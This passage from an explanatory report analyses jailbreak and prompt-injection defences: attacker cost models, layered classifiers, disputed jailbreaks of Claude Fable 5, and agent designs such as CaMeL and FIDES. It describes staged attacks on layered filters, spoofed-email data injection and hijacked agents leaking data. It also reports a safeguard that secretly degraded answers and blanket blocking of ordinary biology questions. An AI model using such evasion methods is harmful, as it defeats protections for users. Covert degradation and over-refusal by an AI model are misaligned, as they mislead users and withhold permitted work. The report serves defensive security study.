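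As in earlier tests, results on fixed attacks look much better. Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from its contests, chosen because they transfer well. Against Opus 5, they succeeded 0.4% of the time with one attempt and 4.8% with 15. Against Fable 5.1, the rates were 0.1% and 1.0%. Among models from other developers, the lowest success rate with 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%.

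Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but refused malicious requests from its own users less often than the other models tested. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when the injection came directly through the chat, but higher ones when it came through tools or outside content. The security company PromptArmor advertises its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark on which any attack succeeds against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released in October. If so, the other benchmarks can no longer measure how many attempts an attack on that model would take.

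### What an attempt costs

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the company's strongest public model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An attempt that sends 5,000 tokens and gets 500 back costs 6 cents. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, the 139 attempts needed for an even chance of at least one success would cost about $8.

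A user who attempts a jailbreak pays this cost. In a prompt injection, the victim pays for the model to read the malicious email, and the attacker pays only to write and send it, plus the cost of any practice on a private account. An automated attacker also has to run its own model, and a human attacker has to spend time. The Arena's prize money came to less than $5 per successful attack, not counting the contestants' time.

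Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to succeed. Suppose an attempt costs 6 cents and a success is worth $10. If every attempt has a 2.5% chance of success, its expected value is 25 cents, and the attacker should continue until one works. Now suppose each attempt has a 5% chance against half of all targets and no chance against the other half, and the attacker cannot tell them apart. The first attempt still has a 2.5% chance, but each failure makes it more likely that the target is one that cannot be breached. After 39 failures, the chance on the next attempt is just below 0.6%, which makes it worth less than 6 cents, so the attacker should move to another target.

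The attacker in this example spends at most $2.34 on any one target. When some targets are harder than others, the hard ones are therefore protected both because attacks on them fail and because sensible attackers soon stop trying. Unequal difficulty also favours attackers who spread a few attempts over many victims. But an attacker who values one particular company's profit forecast at $100,000 has reason to continue for far longer.

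### Work factor and risk-compute curves

Security engineers measure a system's strength by its work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to jailbreaks by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses. The count relies on the estimate that running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL operations. This puts very different kinds of attacks on one scale.

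They compared three kinds of attack. A template attack puts each request into a prewritten prompt that disguises it, so each attempt requires one run of the target model and one run of a judge model that checks the answer. A rewriting attack adds a run of the attacker's own model, which revises the request after each failure. A gradient attack adds a string of tokens to the request, as in Zhan and colleagues' tests. It needs by far the most computation because it tries 128 candidate strings at every step.

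A risk-compute curve shows the share of requests an attack has broken at each amount of computation. An attack may break two models within ten attempts each but need only a tenth as much computation for one as for the other. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise each curve by the computation at which the attack has broken half of the requests. The table gives this figure, in trillions of operations per request, for the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models, which are open models from Alibaba.

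| Attack | Cost at 0.5 billion parameters | Cost at 7 billion | Increase | Requests broken within ten queries at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20-fold | 73% |
| Rewriting | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold | 97% |
| Template | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold | 94% |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model is much better protected against attacks that need a lot of compute but hardly better against those that need little. The success rates support this, since all three attacks succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest model and only the gradient attack did much worse on the largest.

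The increases in computation are weaker evidence. Most of the 20-fold increase comes from the larger model itself, which takes about 15 times as much computation to run, while the attack needed only about a third more steps. The total also includes the judge, which was always the same eight-billion-parameter model. By the paper's formula, the judge takes far more computation to run than the smallest target, and this fixed amount makes the increase smaller for the two attacks that use less computation.

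An attacker can also avoid the extra computation. Gradient attacks need a model's weights, which the leading companies keep secret, but an attacker can develop the attack on a small open model and then use it on the real target. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and used them on a newer model with 8 billion parameters, the attacks succeeded on 15% of requests. More computation on the small model did not help, because the success rate had already levelled off.

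Training made some attacks harder and others easier. Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published a version from each stage of its training, was hardest to break after the first stage, in which it learned from example answers. The template attack then needed 52.4 trillion operations to break half of the requests, compared with 25.7 trillion after the last stage. Extra safety training on another model, Qwen3-4B, raised the compute needed for the rewriting attack from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion operations. But it made the gradient attack more effective, and the share of requests broken within ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on attacks in ordinary language, which gradient attacks do not resemble. On the model with safety training, the compute needed also varied about fivefold between types of harmful request, so an average can hide the types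 that need much less.

All these attacks took little computing time. The gradient attack took about one to three minutes per request (three to ten hours for 200 requests on one graphics processor), and the faster attacks took well under half a minute. A 20-fold increase from such a low base would deter few attackers. The experiments covered only models of up to 8 billion parameters, allowed at most ten queries and did not adapt the attacks to any defence, so they give little indication of how much effort it takes to break a current commercial model.

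### Which side gains more from added computation

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that making a model larger does not reliably make it more robust, while using more computation on an attack steadily raises its success rate. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it resists them, increased the computation attackers needed. But when the defender doubled the computation used for this training, the attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling its own. The training worked better on larger models, so Howe and colleagues think defenders might eventually gain the advantage.

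These results describe rates of growth, but the sums involved are very different. Suppose doubling a $1 million training run raises the cost of a successful attack from $10 to $14. The developer's costs rise by 100% and the attacker's by only 40%, but the developer pays once, while attackers pay for every new attack they have to find. The extra $1 million deters every attack worth between $10 and $14 to the attacker. Whether that justifies the expense depends on how many such attacks there would have been and how much harm they would have done. If attackers can share one universal attack, they too pay only once, and the developer benefits much less.

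Defenders can also use extra computation while the model is running. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that reason in writing before they answer. Letting the models reason for longer lowered the success rate of many kinds of attack, often to near zero, without any training on those attacks. There were important exceptions, and the researchers also explored attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

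Later results mostly point the same way. In Anthropic's test with a graphical interface, switching on reasoning lowered the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 3.57% of attempts to 0.18%. Against the stronger coding attacker, it lowered the rate for Sonnet 5 from 40.30% to 19.47% but raised the rate for Opus 5 from 84.94% to 90.93%. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the Arena's successful attacks on Kimi K2, the attacks worked 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without.

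Unlike training, extra reasoning costs the defender money on every message, and nearly all messages are harmless. If one email in 10,000 is malicious and the assistant spends an extra cent on each, the defender pays $100 for every malicious email. The attacker pays almost nothing for another attempt. Extra reasoning is easier to justify when the agent applies it only before risky actions, such as sending a document to a new address, or when it also improves the agent's ordinary work.

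## Stacking several safeguards

A company can arrange several defences so that an attack has to get past all of them, instead of spending more on one. The defender then needs only one safeguard to work, which reverses the common claim that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Whether a real set of safeguards works this way depends on how they are connected and whether they fail for the same reasons.

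### Series and parallel systems

Reliability engineers call a system a series system if it fails when any part fails, and a parallel system if it works as long as one part works. The terms describe how the failure of parts affects the whole, not how the parts are physically arranged. Three email filters in a row, each able to block a message, form a parallel system because an attack fails if any one of them catches it. An assistant's email, calendar and shared documents form a series system because an attacker needs to get in through only one of them.

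Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, adds an attacker who decides how much effort to spend on each part. If the defender spends t on a part and the attacker spends T, the part holds with probability

t^m / (t^m + T^m),

where m measures how strongly the outcome favours whoever spends more. Suppose m is 1, both sides have the same budget, and both divide it evenly over three parts, which is the best either can do here. Each part then holds half the time. A series system survives with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, and a parallel system with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The budgets are the same in both cases, so the arrangement alone decides who has the advantage.

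Hausken finds that even in a series system, the attacker gains nothing if attacking is expensive enough and m is high enough. According to the same paper, Vicki Bier and colleagues had earlier advised the defender of a series system to equalise the expected damage from an attack on each part, so that no part is an obviously better target.

Most agents combine the two arrangements, with several channels in series and several safeguards on each channel. Hausken shows that enough parallel layers can make up for any finite number of channels. For example, if ten channels have three independent filters each, and each filter misses 10% of attacks, an attack through one channel succeeds 0.1% of the time, and an attacker who tries all ten succeeds about 1% of the time.

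*Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2004) assumes that defensive spending makes each attack more expensive but doesn't change its chance of success. An attacker who must beat every layer should start with the one that has the lowest ratio of attack cost to the chance that it stops the attack, to find out cheaply whether the attempt will fail. Suppose one layer costs $10 to attack and stops half of attacks, while another costs $100 and stops 20%. Starting with the first layer costs $60 on average, and starting with the second costs $108. Azaiez and Bier warn that computer attacks may cost almost nothing, in which case it makes more sense to treat defensive spending as lowering the attacker's chance of success.

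### Shared blind spots

Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 0.1% if their mistakes are independent. If they all miss the same attacks, they will still miss 10%, and the second and third filters add no protection. The table also shows two cases in between, where a small share of attacks gets past every filter and the remaining mistakes are independent.

| Filters | Independent mistakes | 1% of attacks beat every filter | 5% of attacks beat every filter | Identical mistakes |
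|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

Even a 1% shared blind spot makes three filters about ten times worse than they would be if their failures were independent. Hausken's results assume independence, and the paper treats strongly linked parts as one larger part. By that rule, three filters trained on the same examples may count as little more than one.

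An adaptive attacker can also weaken the layers by learning about them separately. If the three filters are independent and the attacker learns only whether an attempt worked, finding an attack takes 1,000 tries on average. But if each refusal reveals which filter was responsible, the attacker can work on one filter at a time, at about ten tries each, for a total of about 30 (strictly 28, because the try that first beats one filter also tests the next). This assumes that the attacker can change the attack to beat the second filter without losing what beat the first. If every change spoils the earlier success, the search takes much longer. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found that staged attacks can defeat layered safeguards that had withstood ordinary ones.

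False alarms increase as a system adds layers. Suppose two independent filters each miss 10% of attacks and each flag 1% of harmless messages. If either can block a message, together they miss only 1% of attacks but block about 2% of harmless messages. If both must flag a message to block it, they block only 0.01% of harmless messages but miss 19% of attacks. The second arrangement is a series system, since the attacker needs to fool only one filter.

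### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes the best-documented layered defence against jailbreaks. It uses two classifiers to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer after every token and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold. The model's training to refuse is a further layer.

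The "constitution" is a list of written rules about what to allow and what to block. For chemistry, it allows explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with purifying restricted ones. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each rule. The researchers then create more examples by translating and rewording these, applying known jailbreaks, and running an automated attacker. When a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

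To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to get ten forbidden questions answered, with prizes of up to $15,000. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets all ten answers in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

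The prototype also refused many legitimate requests. A later version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, not on the version with the low refusal rate.

Further testing broke the two-classifier design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 serious breaks in 695,000 queries, where a serious break drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Four of the 13 drew answers to all eight and took an average of 27 hours each to find. The main weakness was that neither classifier read the whole conversation. A classifier that has not read the request can mistake a disguised answer for a harmless one, a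 problem Glukhov and colleagues had described in theory.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. Testers found two serious breaks in 226,000 queries. One of these breaks produced answers to all eight questions and took 100 hours to find. At the old rate, that many queries would have produced about four breaks, so the improvement could be due to chance. Still, the single classifier with the full conversation did at least as well as two that each had part of it, although it used about 50% more computing power.

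To reduce computation, the researchers then put a lightweight classifier in front, which screens all traffic and passes about 10% to the more compute-intensive one. This is the series arrangement described above, because an attack gets through if either stage misses it. The first stage therefore has to be very sensitive, which is practical because a false alarm there only triggers a second check. The new system used less than a fifth as much computation, and testers found serious breaks at about the same rate as before, five in 569,000 queries. None of the five answered all eight questions in full detail, but experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

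In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The model computes this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two pick up different signals and so can do better together than either alone, as expected of classifiers that don't share all their blind spots. The system flags 0.05% of real traffic and uses a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got all eight questions answered in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

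Disguises that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74% to 32% with one kind of disguise and to 49% with another, both of which had worked against the original design. The gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find other disguises that lower the score less.

### Fable 5 and the disputed jailbreak

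Anthropic used a similar design when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The company considered the underlying model too good at hacking to release without extra safeguards. A probe screens all traffic for harmful hacking requests and passes suspicious cases to a separate classifier. The probe and classifier together determine whether to block a request. Blocked requests usually go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

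Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* repeated Anthropic's statement that over 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic explains in its system card that a public bounty of roughly that length tested Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, while a smaller private bounty tested Fable 5 itself. The table gives these and other results from the card.

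| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private bounty, on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute, on Fable 5's safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, later some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs, mostly on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier jailbreak | One browser exploit and some simpler tasks |
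| Anthropic's automated attacker, on Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

A few days of expert work thus achieved more than a thousand hours of public effort did. The bounty's participants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which would have sped up their search. McKenzie and colleagues warn that any test with a time limit may greatly overestimate security against determined attackers. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand only "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts".

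Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. In a reply to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that this was not a real jailbreak because Pliny had coaxed the model past its own refusals but the separate classifiers were still working. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed, writing in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

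The two sides disagree partly about which layer's failure counts as a jailbreak. If a jailbreak is anything that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, getting past Fable 5's refusals was one. But a parallel system can lose one layer without failing as a whole, although the remaining layers then have to stop more attacks. Anthropic's reply is plausible here, but it relies partly on its own review of usage records, which outsiders cannot check.

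A second bypass had much larger consequences. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got the model to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. The company says that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

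Anthropic also says it deliberately blocks many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. A jailbreak that reaches only into this margin gives an attacker little. The company has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use and how easily others can find them. By these criteria the Amazon bypass was minor, because it let users do nothing they could not already do with older models. But it did show that the classifiers had missed something they were meant to block.

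0DIN, which collects jailbreaks and sells a scanning tool, found 11 that worked on Fable 5 before the suspension cut its testing short, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. These counts support both sides, since Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than the earlier models but not impossible.

### The price for honest users

Fable 5's safety margin was widest in biology, where almost all questions were blocked at launch, including ordinary ones about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Professional research in fields such as virology stayed blocked. Anthropic says in *Made with Fable 5.1* that its newer hacking safeguards interrupt coding sessions about 60% less often. Part of that improvement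 comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic also tried to hide one of Fable 5's safeguards. When the system detected someone using the model to develop a competing AI model, it made the help less effective without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It reversed the policy after an angry reaction, and flagged requests now go visibly to Opus 4.8 (Goldman, 2026, in Fortune). *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, explains why hiding the safeguard was tempting. Attackers can learn from a visible switch exactly what triggers the classifier, so the developer has to block a much wider range of requests to stay ahead of them. Anthropic confirmed that making the safeguard visible would mean more false alarms.

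The hidden safeguard resembled Wu and colleagues' proposal to mislead attackers with useless answers. Its failure shows a drawback that their game leaves out. Any user who got a disappointing answer could suspect secret interference, so far more people worried about it than the safeguard would ever have affected.

Other defences also have side effects. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 jailbreak defences on six small open models. Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, lowered the share of unsafe requests that Gemma 2 accepted from 11% to zero, but it also made the model refuse more than half of a set of safe requests that contained sensitive words. SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of each request, added the most computation. Several defences also made the models worse at ordinary tasks, including questions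 about health and law.

Adding a defence can reduce safety. Self-Paraphrase, which rewords each request before the model answers, raised the share of unsafe requests that Llama 3.1 accepted from 7.5% to 31.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rewording often keeps the harmful intent. It may also remove the wording that would have made the model refuse, in which case the new defence weakens an existing one. The requests were mostly plain ones rather than adaptive attacks, so the results are better evidence of side effects than of how much protection each defence gives.

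### Skilled and unskilled attackers

Some security researchers, including Sander Schulhoff, doubt that the filters security companies sell as "guardrails" are worth buying. Schulhoff ran an early public contest in prompt injection and worked on the tests by Nasr and colleagues. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he argues that vendors test their products on fixed lists of old attacks, and that a filter that stops 99% of attacks still leaves an astronomical number that work. Contestants who faced guardrails took a little longer but did not give up. He adds that guardrails probably make companies overconfident about their security.

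As with the impossibility theorems, how long it takes to find a working attack matters more than how many exist. We also can't infer much about casual attackers from contestants, who had prizes to win and good reason to think they could win. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum may stop when it fails. One of Anthropic's outside testers tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 with harmful hacking requests, and none worked. Safeguards like these probably stop most unskilled attackers, at least until a skilled one publishes a new jailbreak.

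Schulhoff also holds that it is easier to stop a model from giving out weapons information than to protect an agent. A developer can train a model never to explain how to make a nerve agent, but cannot train an email assistant never to send email. Constitutional Classifiers have succeeded only at the easier task. In tests on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's probes did little to stop prompt injection by an attacker with many attempts. So Schulhoff may be right about guardrails for agents even if filters work well for a few narrow, dangerous subjects.

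### Attacks with several steps

Defenders of agents may find the later stages of an attack easier to stop. In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), Schneier, Ben Nassi and colleagues compare prompt injections to malicious software that works in stages. A "kill chain" is the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, so blocking any one of them stops the attack. An attacker might plant an instruction, get past the model's safety training, store the instruction in the agent's memory, spread it to other systems and finally steal data or money. The defender can assume that the first step will sometimes succeed and still have several chances to stop the rest.

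These chances are likely to be more independent than those offered by three filters that all read the same email. For example, a rule about what the agent may write to its memory and a limit on its permissions do not depend on recognising malicious wording. If each of five steps independently succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time.

The argument does not apply to short attacks. An email that makes an assistant forward a profit forecast needs no memory and does not have to spread, so the defender may get only one or two chances to stop it. Even a long attack is easier if the attacker can keep what has already worked. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, an attacker who must start again after every failure needs an average of 62 step attempts to complete it, while one who can resume from the last success needs only ten. An planted instruction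 that survives in an agent's memory lets the attacker resume this way, so the defender also has to find and remove it.

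## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A defender can also assume that planted instructions will sometimes mislead the model, and limit what the agent can do when they do. In the article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that builders have little choice. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if someone with few privileges can trick it into misusing its own greater privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so prompt injection may never go away completely. Builders should plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

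The article recommends safeguards outside the model and repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger cannot send email from the user's account, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email should not be able to either. If the remaining risk is still too high, the job may not suit a language model. This advice holds as long as attackers can mislead the models in use, even if David C's prediction about prompt injection turns out to be wrong.

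Simon Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that a defence that works 99% of the time is worth having because no security fix is perfect. The standard fix for SQL injection works completely, and a programmer who makes a mistake in applying it can correct the mistake and be fully protected again. Several designs try to give agents a comparable guarantee, at least against some attacks.

### How CaMeL carries out a task

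The best-known of these designs is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's idea of using two language models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages and send the summary to their manager, Dana.

The first model, called the privileged model, receives this request and a description of the tools, but none of the email. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, has them summarised and sends the result to Dana. Ordinary software then runs the program line by line and stores the messages as variables. The privileged model can refer to these variables by name but never receives their contents. To get the summary, the software passes the messages to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return text.

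The software also attaches labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains that the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against a policy, which is a short piece of code. For example, a policy might block a call that would send a document to anyone not permitted to read it.

### What CaMeL blocks and what it cannot

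Suppose one of the morning's messages tells the assistant to forward the profit forecast to an outside address. The message may completely fool the quarantined model, but the program has no line that opens the forecast, and text from an email cannot add one. The attack therefore fails regardless of its wording or how often the attacker tries it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity.

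The labels deal with a different attack. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the forecast to the address in the accountant's last email, and an attacker gets a false address into that email. The program then runs as written and sends the forecast to the attacker, unless a policy blocks it because the false address does not belong to a permitted reader. This protection works only if someone has written a suitable policy. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched all policies off in their tests because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary, so their results show only what the fixed plan achieves.

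Neither the plan nor the labels can ensure that the summary is true. A malicious email might make the quarantined model leave out an urgent warning or falsely tell Dana that a customer has signed a contract. The assistant would still do what the user asked, but with false content. A policy could require everything the assistant sends to come from trusted sources, but then it could never send a summary of outside email.

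An attacker can also exploit choices already built into the plan. If the program creates a calendar event whenever a message asks for a meeting, anyone can trigger one by sending such a message. Attacks are even harder to prevent when the user's request gives authority to untrusted text. The privileged model reads text pasted from a malicious website as part of the request, and if the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a document, the document's author decides what the agent does.

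False data can be dangerous even when a defence blocks planted instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an email whose text imitates the format in which the agent receives its messages, so that part of it looks to the model like a second email from a trusted colleague. Against recent agent defences, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but false data of this kind succeeded up to 50%. The agent still performs the user's task, with no sign that anyone has given it a new one. Software could prevent this particular deception by taking the sender's name directly from the mail server's record instead of asking a model to find it.

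### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels come from information-flow control, an older method of tracking how secret or untrusted data spreads through a program. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents in FIDES, a Microsoft system. A value made from several others gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann and Dana may read one email, and Dana and Eve another, a summary of both may go only to Dana. The summary is also labeled untrusted if either email is untrusted.

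Under these rules, once an ordinary agent has read a stranger's email, its whole conversation counts as untrusted, and a strict policy blocks every important action from then on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, makes the same point about an email-sending tool whose policy check would always fail. To avoid this problem, FIDES hides untrusted values in variables, as CaMeL does, but FIDES's planning model chooses one step at a time, so it can respond to what the agent finds.

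For example, a user might ask the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create an event if there is one. A quarantined model reads the emails and answers only yes or no. The planner sees this answer. If it is yes, the planner asks for the date, time and participants in a fixed format, and these details go directly to the calendar tool without passing through the planner. A stranger can influence the yes-or-no answer, but that answer cannot contain an instruction.

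Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none against FIDES with them on. Adding the same policies to an ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but without attacks that agent completed only 42% of tasks on average across AgentDojo's four task groups, compared with 50% for FIDES and 84% for the undefended agent.

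### Simpler restrictions

Many assistants do not need such an elaborate design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on one principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. In the strictest design, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer service chatbot could work this way if it only had to send people to the right page. In another, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, and the agent then emails the invoices to the accounts department. A malicious file can trick the separate model into counting it as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the agent treats the other files. CaMeL is the most flexible of the six designs because the model writes a whole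 program.

The long-standing principle of least privilege is to give a program only the permissions its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it may do there. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested permission limits on the assumption that the attacker fully controls the model. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. In 14 cases, the limits could not distinguish the attack from the user's task because both involved the same type of action. For example, an agent with permission to change a scheduled payment for the user can also change it for an attacker.

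Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent working without supervision have at most two of three properties in any one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An email assistant normally has all three. Its builder could remove one by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, keeping it away from real private data, or letting it send messages only to trusted recipients or with the user's approval.

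A hijacked agent can still do harm when it can send messages only to trusted recipients. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker may want the assistant to write to the user's own coworker, for example to ask for approval of a risky action or to say that a security alert is a false alarm. The rule keeps the forecast inside the company but does not prevent such messages. Meta also warns that its own rule leaves some dangers uncovered, such as false information in the agent's answers.

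Asking the user to approve each important action would stop many of these attacks if the user read every request carefully. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to work fairly well on a desktop computer, where the user can see the draft, and worse through a voice interface. Even a careful user may miss data hidden in invisible characters. Tired users may approve anything, so confirmation is most useful when the agent rarely asks for it.

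### The cost in completed tasks

All these designs make agents less useful, but the measured loss varies greatly. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports results for CaMeL and for Progent, which enforces least privilege on an agent's tools. *Twin Agent* (2026) tested CaMeL on a weaker model. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Without it | With it |
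|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, in the original test | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 31% |
| FIDES on GPT-4o | 84% | 50% |
| Progent on GPT-4o | 79% | 76% |

CaMeL reduced the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 41.5% to zero, and Progent reduced it on GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%. Progent looks like the better trade-off in these results, but it completed less than 30% of tasks when Wang and colleagues tested it on their own benchmark, where the agent has to act on what it finds. They used GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than GPT-4o, which may explain part of the difference.

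CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured its effect on five models in a benchmark of professional tasks. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model has to write a program for handling data it has never seen, and models that are better at programming do this more successfully.

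Wrongly blocked actions do the most damage in tasks with many steps, because a single one can ruin the whole task. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unnecessary permission a defence leaves open, found that CaMeL on Claude Sonnet 5 scored 70% for allowing what tasks required, but allowed everything required in only 37 of 92 tasks. A permission assistant on the same model allowed everything required in 82. The assistant left 25 of 609 possible attacks open, compared with 16 for CaMeL, so a large gain in usefulness came with a fairly small loss of security.

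CaMeL also requires more computation than an undefended agent. *CapLite* (2026) tested 15 models and found that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, while an undefended agent used 28,000. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. CapLite, a simpler design for small models, let none through and used only 17,100 tokens per task, which suggests that much of CaMeL's extra computation is avoidable.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 41 defences of all kinds, including filters and special training, and found that 33 need extra computation, 7 require a major redesign of the agent, and 10 need a person to take part, for example by writing policies or granting permissions. They judged that 34 cannot handle tasks in which the agent must decide what to do from material it reads during the task. None protects against attacks that only stop the agent from working, such as trapping it in an endless loop.

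In one set of tests, a defence that has a second model check each action took about three times as long as an undefended agent. Progent was faster than the undefended agent, but only because it refused so many tasks early. Progent and MELON stopped nearly all attacks meant to switch the agent to a forbidden tool, but did little against false content that changed a tool's settings or the agent's choice between permitted actions.

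Some of the lost usefulness comes from planners that do not account for the policies and keep proposing actions that the software blocks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a planner that accounts for the policies from the start. It completed more tasks and relied less on human approval than earlier systems that enforced the same policies.

### Agents that use a screen or other agents

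A fixed plan is much harder to write for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the planner cannot know what will appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model prepare for many possibilities, such as a cookie pop-up or a failed click. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan went unused.

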